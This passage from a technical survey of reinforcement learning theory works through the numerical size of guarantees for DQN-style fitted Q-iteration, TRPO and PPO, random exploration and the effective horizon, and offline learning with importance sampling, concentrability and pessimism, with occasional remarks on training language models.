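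Their theorem also requires a width of order β¹²T¹³H¹⁴, where β is the size of the bonus, T is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps per episode. For 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, T¹³H¹⁴ alone exceeds 10⁵⁷. DQN's layers are about 512 neurons wide, according to Liu, Viano and Cevher's *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ϵ-Greedy Exploration*.

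Even with unlimited width, the bound would be uninformative. With the common squared exponential kernel, ten-dimensional inputs and one-step episodes, Yang and colleagues' regret bound is of order (log T)¹⁶√T. Ignoring constants, this exceeds the largest possible regret until about 10⁷¹ episodes. Networks in the near-linear regime also lose much of what makes them useful. Learning even a single ReLU neuron in this regime takes a number of samples exponential in d.

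Theorems about fitted Q-iteration cover more realistic networks. This algorithm, an idealised form of DQN, repeatedly fits a network to the Bellman update of the previous one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proves error bounds for sparse ReLU networks, in which most weights are zero. The bounds require the targets to be compositions of smooth functions, the Bellman update to preserve that structure, and the data to cover the states that other policies visit. The analysis also treats the stored transitions as independent, although successive steps of an episode are closely related.

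Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, remove both the independence assumption and the need for sparse networks. Their assumptions are easier to compare with practice one at a time:

- The states are points in a d-dimensional cube, and there are finitely many actions. This suits a robot's sensor readings better than text.
- The training data come from a stationary process whose memory fades exponentially. A DQN agent's policy changes as it learns, so its data are not stationary.
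- The noise in the targets has the same distribution for every state and action. Even the sorting machine violates this, because going slow has a certain outcome and going fast does not.
- The Bellman update of every network in the class is a composition of smooth functions, possibly with a low intrinsic dimension. There is no practical way to check this for a large network.
- The data cover the states reached by all the policies that arise during learning, a condition called concentrability.

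With n dependent transitions, the error bound falls as n^(−s/(2s+2d)), compared with n^(−s/(2s+d)) for independent data, where s is the smoothness of the target's hardest component and d is that component's intrinsic dimension. Both bounds also contain a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. With that γ, s = 2 and d = 10, and ignoring the remaining constants, an average error of 10% of the maximum value requires about 10³⁶ transitions for dependent data and 10²¹ for independent data. DQN's replay memory holds about a million transitions.

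Halgryn and colleagues also measured the dependence in three small control problems. It faded along trajectories in all three, though slowly in the pole-balancing task CartPole. Within the training batches, it faded roughly exponentially. This supports the fading-memory assumption, but only for their sampler, which draws contiguous blocks. The theorem does not cover DQN's usual method of drawing transitions uniformly with replacement.

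Guarantees can hold for networks of practical size. Liu and colleagues analyse ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it currently values most and occasionally a random one. For targets of smoothness α and T episodes, their sparse networks need a width of about T^(d/(2α+d)) and a depth of about log T. With d = α = 10 and a million episodes, the width is roughly 100 neurons per layer, smaller than DQN. Liu and colleagues still assume independent training samples and an exact solution to every regression problem.

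If rewards are sparse, as when a checker scores only a finished answer, the worst-case regret bound over T episodes of 20 steps is of order T^(21/22), even for arbitrarily smooth targets. At that rate, reducing the average regret per episode tenfold takes 10²² times as many episodes.

Huang and colleagues obtain polynomial sample bounds for two-layer ReLU networks, given a simulator and a completeness assumption. Their units have no bias term, so each one is active on half of all input directions and cannot be confined to a small cap. The simulator must produce a state and action for any feature vector in a large ball. A physical control problem might come close to meeting this requirement, but text cannot, because there are only finitely many strings of a given length.

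All these theorems concern fully connected networks that estimate Q-values. Language models instead use transformers, and their training usually adjusts the policy directly.

### Complexity on inputs that occur

A defender of these methods can reply that the eluder dimension measures a worst case, in which an adversary chooses both the true function and the order of the inputs. Li notes that several papers have found its guarantees too loose to show how many samples a problem needs. In the drug example, a sensible order takes seven trials, compared with 100 for the adversary's. Real inputs may also occupy a small part of the space. If each input to a network is a list of 1,000 numbers but all the inputs lie in a five-dimensional subspace, the cap construction with ε = 0.1 yields about 56 caps instead of 10³⁴⁹.

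This defence has some formal support. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) define a localised version of the dimension that counts only small errors, from functions already close to the truth. For logistic models, which pass a linear function through an S-shaped curve, the ordinary dimension can grow exponentially with the allowed size S of the weights. The localised dimension grows only in proportion to the number of features, up to logarithms. The exponential dependence on S moves into a separate term, of order e^S, that barely grows with the number of rounds. Localisation alone does not help with the ReLU unit, because the caps construction can be adapted to any small error.

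The case for networks therefore depends mostly on which inputs and functions arise in practice, which researchers could measure. They could go through an agent's inputs in the order it met them and, at each one, train a copy of the network to change its output on that input as much as possible while keeping its outputs on all earlier inputs the same. If the number of large changes levelled off as data accumulated, the network would be behaving like a class with a low eluder dimension on those inputs. A network with billions of weights can probably change its output on almost any new input, so the result would depend on how far the weights are allowed to move. Training could also fail to find a large change that is possible, so a low count would suggest a low eluder dimension but not prove it.

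Coverability is easier to estimate for language models, because they give the exact probability of any answer. For one prompt and N saved versions of a model, researchers could take the highest probability that any version gives to each answer, then add these up over all answers. This sum always lies between 1 and N and can be estimated from samples. A sum near 1 would mean that the versions write much the same answers, so data from one would cover the rest, while a sum near N would mean that each version mostly writes answers the others would almost never produce. Either result would apply only to the saved versions, whereas a guarantee for the whole training run requires a bound that holds for every policy the run could reach.

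## Guarantees for one algorithm, training with another

A theorem about a learning algorithm applies to a policy only if that algorithm trained the policy. Few people train large networks with R-max, UCBVI or GOLF. Most use PPO or one of its relatives, which add no exploration bonus and take much larger steps than any proof allows. PPO descends from an algorithm with a proven guarantee, but researchers gave up parts of that guarantee to get an algorithm that worked in practice.

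### Updates that cannot make a policy worse

The original guarantee is that each update leaves the policy at least as good as before. This is weaker than a PAC or regret bound, but errors in the learner's value estimates can still break it. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, a policy that acts greedily on them can be worse than the old one by 2γε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 198ε.

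Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with conservative policy iteration. On each step, the new policy follows a candidate policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise.

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, both under the old policy. The candidate only needs a positive average advantage, 𝔸, over the states the old policy visits, so it may choose badly in some of them. If α is small, the agent seldom follows the candidate, so it mostly stays in the states over which 𝔸 was averaged. With rewards between 0 and 1, and returns rescaled to the same range, setting α = (1−γ)𝔸/4 guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/8. For γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy follows the candidate on about one action in 4,000 and improves by at least 0.00125.

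The algorithm stops after at most 72/τ² updates, when the learner can no longer find a candidate whose average advantage clearly exceeds its tolerance τ. The final policy may still be far from optimal, because an optimal policy may visit different states. Even if the two policies visited the same states equally often, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 with γ = 0.99 would require τ = 0.0005 and could take up to 288 million updates.

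Mixtures are also awkward to use with neural networks because every update adds another network to the mixture. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the method still has no version that uses function approximation and keeps the guarantee for each step.

### The TRPO bound in numbers

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any two policies, so that one network could replace another. Their method, TRPO, uses a surrogate objective L. This takes the old policy's return and adds the advantages of the new policy's actions, weighted by how often the old policy visits each state. The surrogate can be wrong because the new policy visits different states. The theorem bounds that error:

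$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

Here η is the expected discounted return and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is the old return. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side therefore never makes the policy worse.

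With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the KL divergence is 39,600ε. A typical TRPO step has a KL divergence of 0.01, which gives a penalty of 396ε. To compare this with the possible gain, one can use Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) states in the form

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

The total variation distance on the left is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. It is at most 0.071 when the KL divergence is 0.01. Moving that much probability from the worst action to the best gains at most 2 × 0.071 × ε per step, or about 14ε over an effective horizon of 100 steps. The penalty is therefore about 28 times the largest possible gain.

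The gain shrinks with the square root of the KL divergence and the penalty shrinks in proportion to it, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the step is small enough. This requires a KL divergence below about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than the usual step. Even at the best step size, the certified improvement is at most 0.13ε. Schulman and colleagues used a slightly loose inequality in their penalty. Tightening it would raise the threshold to about 0.00005, which is still 200 times smaller than the usual step.

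Schulman and colleagues were open about this, writing that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". The practical version of TRPO differs from the theorem in three ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they set to 0.01 in all their experiments.
- It limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the maximum over all states.
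- It uses estimated advantages, while the theorem assumes exact ones.

In the 2015 experiments, the average-divergence version learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A comparison method with a fixed penalty did not learn to hop or walk forward. The maximum-divergence version was practical only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned slightly more slowly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that limiting the average divergence does give a guarantee, but only on how much worse the policy can become in one update.

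### What PPO leaves out

PPO removes the limit on KL divergence as well. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that its aim was to imitate TRPO's steady improvement with a simpler optimiser, and that a fixed penalty had not been enough in experiments. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\}\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)},$$

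where A is the estimated advantage. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still no longer improves the objective. But nothing pulls the ratio back if it overshoots. All ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping, and the learning rate decides how far it goes.

Clipping would not restore the guarantee even if it kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, because the policy could still move a tenth of the probability in each state. The total variation version of the TRPO bound then gives a penalty of 396ε, the same as before, while the possible gain is at most 20ε.

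Another theoretical defence of PPO comes from *Mirror Learning* (2022), which gives general conditions under which policy updates improve steadily and converge. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that PPO's clipped objective meets these conditions, although the objective defines no formal trust region (a set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable). The guarantee applies to an idealised update that uses exact advantages and can improve the policy separately in every state. A network shares its weights across states and learns from samples, so an update that improves the policy in most states will usually make it worse in a few. *Mirror Learning* also notes that PPO fails to limit the size of its updates, whether measured by KL divergence or by probability ratios.

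For language models, the classical bound gives no useful guarantee. Their training usually has no discounting (γ = 1), and the bound's penalty grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that at γ = 1, TRPO's trust region does not allow the policy to change. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore derives bounds in which the length of the answer replaces 1/(1−γ).

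Those bounds are finite, but *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the classical error bounds grow with the square of the answer's length. Ignoring constants, a KL divergence of one in a million at each token of a 1,000-token answer gives a penalty of 1, the full range of a pass-or-fail reward. The paper derives bounds that grow more slowly, but they depend on the largest divergence at any token, which PPO cannot control because it clips each token separately. The paper therefore excludes from the update every answer that violates the trust region. This gives non-vacuous improvement guarantees for long answers, although an engineer still has to estimate the surrogate from a limited number of answers.

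The paper also identifies a more mundane gap between analysis and practice. The data come from a different policy than the one the formula assumes, because the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities, and because the weights may have changed since the answers were generated.

Later methods still draw on the bound without satisfying it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits on early tokens, because a change there affects all later tokens. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the TRPO bound but replaces the maximum divergence with an average over the batch, as TRPO did in 2015.

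### Measuring the ingredients

A method could violate the assumptions of its proof and still work for roughly the reasons the proof gives. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested whether this was true of TRPO and PPO by measuring what the two algorithms compute while training simulated robots.

Ilyas and colleagues first examined the gradient, the direction in which the algorithm changes the weights. Standard implementations estimate it from about 2,000 state-action pairs. These estimates agreed poorly with one based on ten million pairs, particularly on harder tasks and later in training. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative, yet the agents kept improving.

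The value network, whose estimates of state values help to estimate advantages, had a similar problem. It fitted its training targets well, but those targets depend partly on its own earlier estimates, and its predictions differed from the true values by about 50%. It was still useful, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

The result most relevant to the theory is that steps that raised the surrogate also raised the true reward early in training, but often lowered it later. Using far more data largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, so sampling noise cannot fully explain the problem in PPO.

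In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine details in the standard PPO implementation that the original PPO paper barely mentions or omits, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and gradually lowering the learning rate. They then trained at least 80 agents for almost every combination of algorithm and task below. The numbers are average rewards.

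| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping, with extra details | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Without the extra details, PPO and TRPO performed about equally well on two of the three tasks. Adding the details usually mattered more than switching algorithms, and PPO with the details but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no details on all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the two modified algorithms, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for them but used a fixed set for standard PPO.

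They also found that PPO's largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence stayed small in well-tuned runs. Keeping the policies close together depended on the optimiser and the extra details as well as on the objective.

*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) also suggests that trust regions are not the main explanation. It found no clear correlation between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. It attributes most of the advantage of TRPO and PPO over the older, simpler policy gradient method to more frequent updates of the value network, which make its estimates more accurate. All these measurements come from standard control benchmarks, and Engstrom and colleagues' networks had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The proof does not carry over to a language model, and the exact percentages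 may not either.

### Random exploration

Even a guarantee of steady improvement would not ensure that the agent ever finds a reward. PPO and DQN explore mostly at random, which can take a very long time to reach one. In an example from Kakade and Langford, an agent starts at one end of a chain of 50 states, with the goal at the other end. Two of its three actions move it back and one moves it forward, so if it acts at random, it takes about 3×10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until then, every estimate of the gradient is zero, which is very close to the true gradient in size but gives no information about its direction.

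Yet random exploration often works. Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, their collection of 155 deterministic environments, to find out when. It contains shortened versions of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. The environments have between 3 and 18 actions and last between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers enumerated every state, tens of millions in the largest environments, which let them calculate the optimal policy exactly, along with the quantities that appear in various theoretical bounds.

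In about two thirds of the environments, an agent acts optimally if it computes the Q-function of the policy that picks every action uniformly at random, and then always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

| Is acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it. In the 15 environments that lacked the property but where PPO still succeeded, looking a few steps ahead before applying the random policy's values also worked.

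### The effective horizon

To turn this pattern into a bound, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a very simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It builds up a sequence of actions one step at a time:

1. From the current step, it lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, it runs m episodes. In each one, it repeats the actions it has already fixed, takes the k actions, and then acts at random until the end.
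3. It finds the sequence with the highest average return, fixes the first action of that sequence and moves on to the next step.

In an environment with A actions and H steps, this takes H²Aᵏm time steps. If mₖ is the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k\,\big(k + \log_A m_k\big),$$

and GORP needs H² times A to the power H_eff steps. (This is a different quantity from 1/(1−γ), which also goes by the name "effective horizon".) Suppose an environment has three actions and 100 steps, and GORP succeeds with k = 1 and m = 81. The effective horizon is then 5, and GORP needs 2.4 million time steps, compared with 3×10⁴⁹ in the worst case.

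Rewards can arrive late without making the effective horizon long. If an agent earns one point for each correct action but receives all the points at the end, a correct action still measurably raises the average return of GORP's random episodes. The effective horizon is long when a reward requires many correct actions together, as in the combination lock. For any algorithm and any effective horizon, some environment requires that algorithm to take a number of steps exponential in the effective horizon.

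To calculate mₖ for each k up to a limit, a program searched for the smallest m at which it could prove that GORP fails less than half the time, working backwards through the table of states. This gave much tighter bounds than a simple formula. For one empty MiniGrid room, the formula puts the effective horizon below 8.52, which corresponds to 116 million steps, while the program's bound of 1.64 corresponds to about 61,000.

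Laidlaw and colleagues then ran PPO and DQN for five million steps in every environment. DQN found an optimal policy in 117 of them and PPO in 95. The next table shows how well each bound predicted the number of steps the algorithms needed. "Typical error" is the median factor by which the bound was too high or too low. "Accuracy" is how often the best threshold on the bound correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed.

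| Bound | PPO: correlation | PPO: typical error | PPO: accuracy | DQN: correlation | DQN: typical error | DQN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7×10¹⁰ | 63% | 0.15 | 6×10¹⁰ | 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6 million | 72% | 0.27 | 4 million | 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% | 0.58 | 80,000 | 85% |
| Tabular (SAT) | 0.26 | 20 | 67% | 0.31 | 31 | 77% |
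| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% | 0.74 | 67 | 86% |

The covering length is the number of random episodes needed to try every action in every state. The planning window is how far ahead an agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. SAT is the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. R-max is guaranteed to need no more than this in a deterministic environment, where one visit is enough to learn what an action does.

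SAT has the smallest typical error for both algorithms, but it is a poor guide to which environments are hard. For an environment with ten million states, 18 actions and 200 steps, SAT is 36 billion steps, or 7,200 times PPO's entire budget. For the combination lock with four actions and 20 steps, SAT is only 1,680 steps, while an agent exploring at random needs about a trillion episodes. The bound is correct for R-max in both cases, but it does not apply to PPO.

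The effective horizon is clearly the best predictor of PPO's results, and it correlates with them slightly more strongly than DQN's results do (0.77). For DQN, it is only slightly more accurate than two older bounds, which are right 85% of the time. Always predicting that DQN succeeds would be right 75% of the time.

It did less well at predicting the effect of reward shaping, in which engineers add intermediate rewards to make a task easier. Across 77 modified grid worlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window had a higher correlation for DQN, at 0.70. For PPO, the typical error was a factor of 2.4, compared with only 1.3 when assuming no change.

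This study does not prove that PPO will succeed when the effective horizon is short. The theorems cover GORP and two variants that resemble PPO and DQN more closely, and the link to the real algorithms is a correlation. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the environment, and anyone with that table could compute the optimal policy directly. The definition does not account for generalisation either, since GORP learns nothing about one state from another. The researchers did run GORP on seven full-length Atari games, where it beat both PPO and DQN in two and at least one of them in three more.

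### Chance and function approximation

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, so it fails if the environment is random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces GORP's averages with regression. Its algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, trains a network to predict the random policy's returns, and improves those predictions with a few steps of fitted Q-iteration. The number of samples SQIRL needs is exponential only in a stochastic version of the effective horizon. The main assumption about the network is that it predicts accurately on new data from the same distribution as its training data, which is more plausible than assuming a low eluder dimension.

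To test this, the researchers made the BRIDGE environments random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the agent repeats its previous action. PPO then solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none where both failed. This supports the idea that PPO, DQN and SQIRL succeed for similar reasons. However, the researchers searched for SQIRL's best settings in each environment and tuned PPO and DQN only slightly, so the totals make SQIRL look better than it would in ordinary use.

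A separate line of theory analyses ε-greedy exploration, with its occasional random actions. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, define a "myopic exploration gap" for each policy the agent might currently prefer. In the tabular case it is

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi',\,c}\; \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}},$$

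where π′ is some better policy, and c is large enough that neither π nor π′ visits any state-action pair more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is large if a clearly better policy lies within easy reach of random deviations. The agent uses policies with at least a given gap in at most about H²d/gap² episodes, where d is the Bellman-Eluder dimension. A lower bound of d/gap² shows that the dependence on the gap is unavoidable.

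Suppose the agent chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps and acts at random 10% of the time. If changing one action would raise the return by 0.1, the exploring agent makes that change and no other in about one episode in 176, and 1/gap² is about 18,000. If the only better policy changes all 20 actions and raises the return by 1, then 1/gap² is about 10³². Random exploration therefore works when an agent can improve through a series of small changes, each of which raises the return by itself.

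The algorithm this theorem covers is much closer to DQN than R-max is, but the theorem assumes realizability, Bellman completeness and a small Bellman-Eluder dimension. These assumptions are hard to justify for large networks. Laidlaw and colleagues also judged the theorem's bounds impractical and often vacuous.

Uniformly random exploration is impractical for text because random tokens almost never form a correct answer. GORP's analysis also allows a better explorer, such as a pretrained policy. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, GORP needs at most about H²A·log(2H)/p steps, where p is the explorer's smallest chance of success after any action that still leaves success possible. With a vocabulary of A = 100,000 tokens and an answer of H = 100 tokens, the bound is about 5 billion generated tokens for a single prompt, even if p were 1. In practice p would be tiny, because it is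 the lowest chance of success across all openings that could still lead to a correct answer, including strange ones.

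## Learning from data gathered by another policy

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction. A hospital learning a treatment policy from its past records, for example, cannot try an action and observe the result, as PPO, DQN and GORP can. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, and might be that of a group of doctors or an older program.

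Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's return from data that another policy collected. A supervised learner can test a predictor by counting its mistakes on held-out examples, but a new treatment policy has no equally simple test, because the records show only what followed the doctors' choices. Offline learning requires this estimate both to choose between candidate policies and to test the final one.

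### Reweighting logged episodes

Importance sampling weights each logged episode by how much more likely it is under the target policy π than under the behaviour policy π_D. It then averages the weighted returns, where G is the return of an episode:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a^i_t|s^i_t)}{\pi_D(a^i_t|s^i_t)}\right)G_i.$$

The transition probabilities cancel, so only the action probabilities remain. The estimate is right on average if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take. It needs no value function, and the process doesn't have to be Markov. It therefore works for any neural network with known action probabilities, including a language model.

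The drawback is that the weights multiply across steps. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some unsafe action one time in 11, and the target policy never takes it but is otherwise the same. Every other action is then 1.1 times as likely under the target policy. Over 100 steps, an episode without the unsafe action has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and every other episode has a weight of zero. Only about one logged episode in 13,800 contributes to the estimate. With 1,000 steps, fewer than one in 10⁴¹ does.

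Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that companies use this method for one-step decisions, where the weight is a single ratio. In longer episodes, the ratios are multiplied across steps, and the weights stay small only if the two policies are very similar. For an episode of H steps, a ratio of at most 1 + 1/H per step keeps the product below 2.72.

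Before deploying a policy, an engineer usually wants a lower bound on its return, which is the aim of high-confidence off-policy evaluation. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues derived such a bound from an inequality designed for importance-weighted returns, which *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) described as the state of the art. A simpler bound, which *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) applies to one-step decisions, uses the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least 1−δ,

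$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where σ̂² is the sample variance of the weighted returns and b is their largest possible value. In the 100-step example, with returns between 0 and 1, both can be about 13,800. A lower bound within 0.1 of the estimate, at 95% confidence, can then require 12 million logged episodes.

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a learning algorithm can also use the bound to search for policies whose lower bound meets a required level of performance, such as that of the behaviour policy.

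### Covering states instead of episodes

Importance sampling does not use the fact that different episodes pass through the same states. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy acts at random. If episodes last 20 steps, only one in a million consists entirely of the first action, so importance sampling needs millions of episodes to evaluate a policy that always takes it. Yet a few hundred observations of that action are enough to estimate its average reward.

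Methods that estimate a Q-function can use this structure. Their accuracy depends on the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover a policy:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Here d^π(s,a) is the share of time policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and μ(s,a) is that pair's share of the data. In the one-state example, the coefficient is 2 regardless of episode length. If π ever takes an action in a state where the data could not contain that pair, the coefficient is infinite, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

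If the function class F is Bellman complete for π, one can estimate the policy's return from n transitions with an error of at most about

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where V_max is the largest possible return. The error in the estimated return is the Q-function's average Bellman error in the states that π visits, divided by 1−γ. Training makes the squared Bellman error small on the data, and it can be at most C_π times larger where π goes.

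This bound does not depend on the number of states, but it still requires a lot of data for a network. For a class of networks with a million 16-bit weights, log|F| is about 11 million. With γ = 0.99 and C_π = 2, and ignoring constants, the bound requires about 2×10¹³ transitions to guarantee an error of at most 10% of the maximum return.

An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimated return needs a small concentrability coefficient for every policy in the class, because a badly estimated policy might look best. This requirement is called all-policy concentrability. Coverability is the smallest all-policy coefficient possible over all datasets, and it is extremely large for text if the class contains every policy. Single-policy concentrability, or partial coverage, requires only that the data cover one good policy.

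Even single-policy coverage is hard to get for text. A model can reach each history in only one way, so the ratio in C_π is the likelihood ratio of a whole text, just as in importance sampling. In the example with a ratio of 1.1 per step, C_π is again 13,800. The function class can ease the coverage requirement, because the bound depends on how much larger the Bellman errors of functions in the class are under π than on the data. With linear features, Jiang and Xie show that the data only need to cover the target policy's average feature vector, though this still requires Bellman completeness.

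### Pessimism

Partial coverage is enough only if the algorithm avoids choosing policies that look good by chance. Suppose doctors have given one drug to 10,000 patients, of whom 80% recovered, and 1,000 other drugs to two patients each. If half of all patients recover on those other drugs, both patients will recover on about 250 of them. An algorithm that picks the drug with the highest average recovery rate would choose one of these 250 over the first drug.

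A pessimistic algorithm instead chooses the option with the highest lower confidence bound. If all the bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, a standard inequality gives a lower bound of about 78% for the well-tested drug and zero for the rest. The chosen option's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any alternative. Compared with any given alternative, the algorithm therefore loses at most the gap between that alternative's true value and its lower bound. Uncertainty about the other options does not affect this limit.

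*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends this to sequences of decisions:

1. For each candidate policy, the algorithm keeps every Q-function whose estimated Bellman error on the data is small enough to be due to chance.
2. It finds the lowest starting value that any of these functions gives the policy. This is a lower bound on the policy's return, because the true Q-function is among those kept.
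3. It chooses the policy with the highest lower bound.

With high probability, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for any comparison policy π in the class Π. The algorithm can therefore compete with any policy the data cover, without knowing which policies those are. The behaviour policy has a coefficient of 1, so if it belongs to the class, the new policy should be at most slightly worse. The theorem requires the function class to contain the Q-function of every candidate policy and to be Bellman complete for the comparison policy.

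These steps are difficult to carry out with neural networks because the second is a hard optimisation problem. Jiang and Xie explain how the usual substitutes lose the guarantee. One practical version relies on ordinary Bellman updates, which fix the values of later steps before pessimism about the start can affect them. Another subtracts an exploration bonus like LSVI-UCB's, computed from the network's last layer, but the proof covers only fixed linear features.

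A third approach penalises the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. This is a weak constraint, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the 100-step example, the divergence is only 0.095 per step, or 9.5 per episode, even though the ratio for a whole episode reaches 13,800.

Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL) in 2020. It adds a training penalty that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy would favour relative to the Q-values of actions in the data. Until 2026, analyses of how much data CQL needs covered only the tabular case.

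The form of pessimism matters too. Methods that estimate Q* often take the plausible Q-function with the lowest optimal value and follow its best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei show how this rule can fail in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. Suppose that actions x and y are worth 1 and 0 under one hypothesis, and 0.49 and 0.51 under another. The second hypothesis has the lower optimal value, so the rule chooses y, which loses 1 if the first hypothesis is true. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case value gives x, which loses at most 0.02.

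### Coverage without completeness

Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured that realizability and all-policy concentrability are not enough for efficient offline learning. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They construct environments with two actions and a class of two candidate functions that contains the Q-function of every policy. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16, but any algorithm still needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, to avoid losing a constant fraction of the maximum return.

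The difficulty comes from over-coverage, Foster and colleagues' term for a dataset that includes states no policy can reach. The learner can't easily distinguish these states from the reachable ones. Collecting the data with real policies removes the unreachable states, but a second construction shows that the difficulty remains. The number of samples needed is still polynomial in S or exponential in either the concentrability coefficient C or the effective horizon. The factor for C is 2^(C/32), which reaches a million only at C = 640.

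These results rule out a guarantee that is independent of the number of states, but they do not show that every large problem needs an impractical amount of data. Ignoring constants, the S^(1/3) lower bound is only 10,000 for a trillion states. The bound also requires randomness in the environment. A fully deterministic environment has no double-sampling problem, so realizability and all-policy concentrability are enough. The bound therefore does not apply to text generation with a deterministic checker, but that setting cannot satisfy all-policy concentrability.

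### Four candidate functions

Bellman completeness restores learning when the data cover all policies. In 2026, Liu, Snyder and Wei showed that this is no longer true when the class contains Q* but the data cover only an optimal policy. Their simplest example has three steps:

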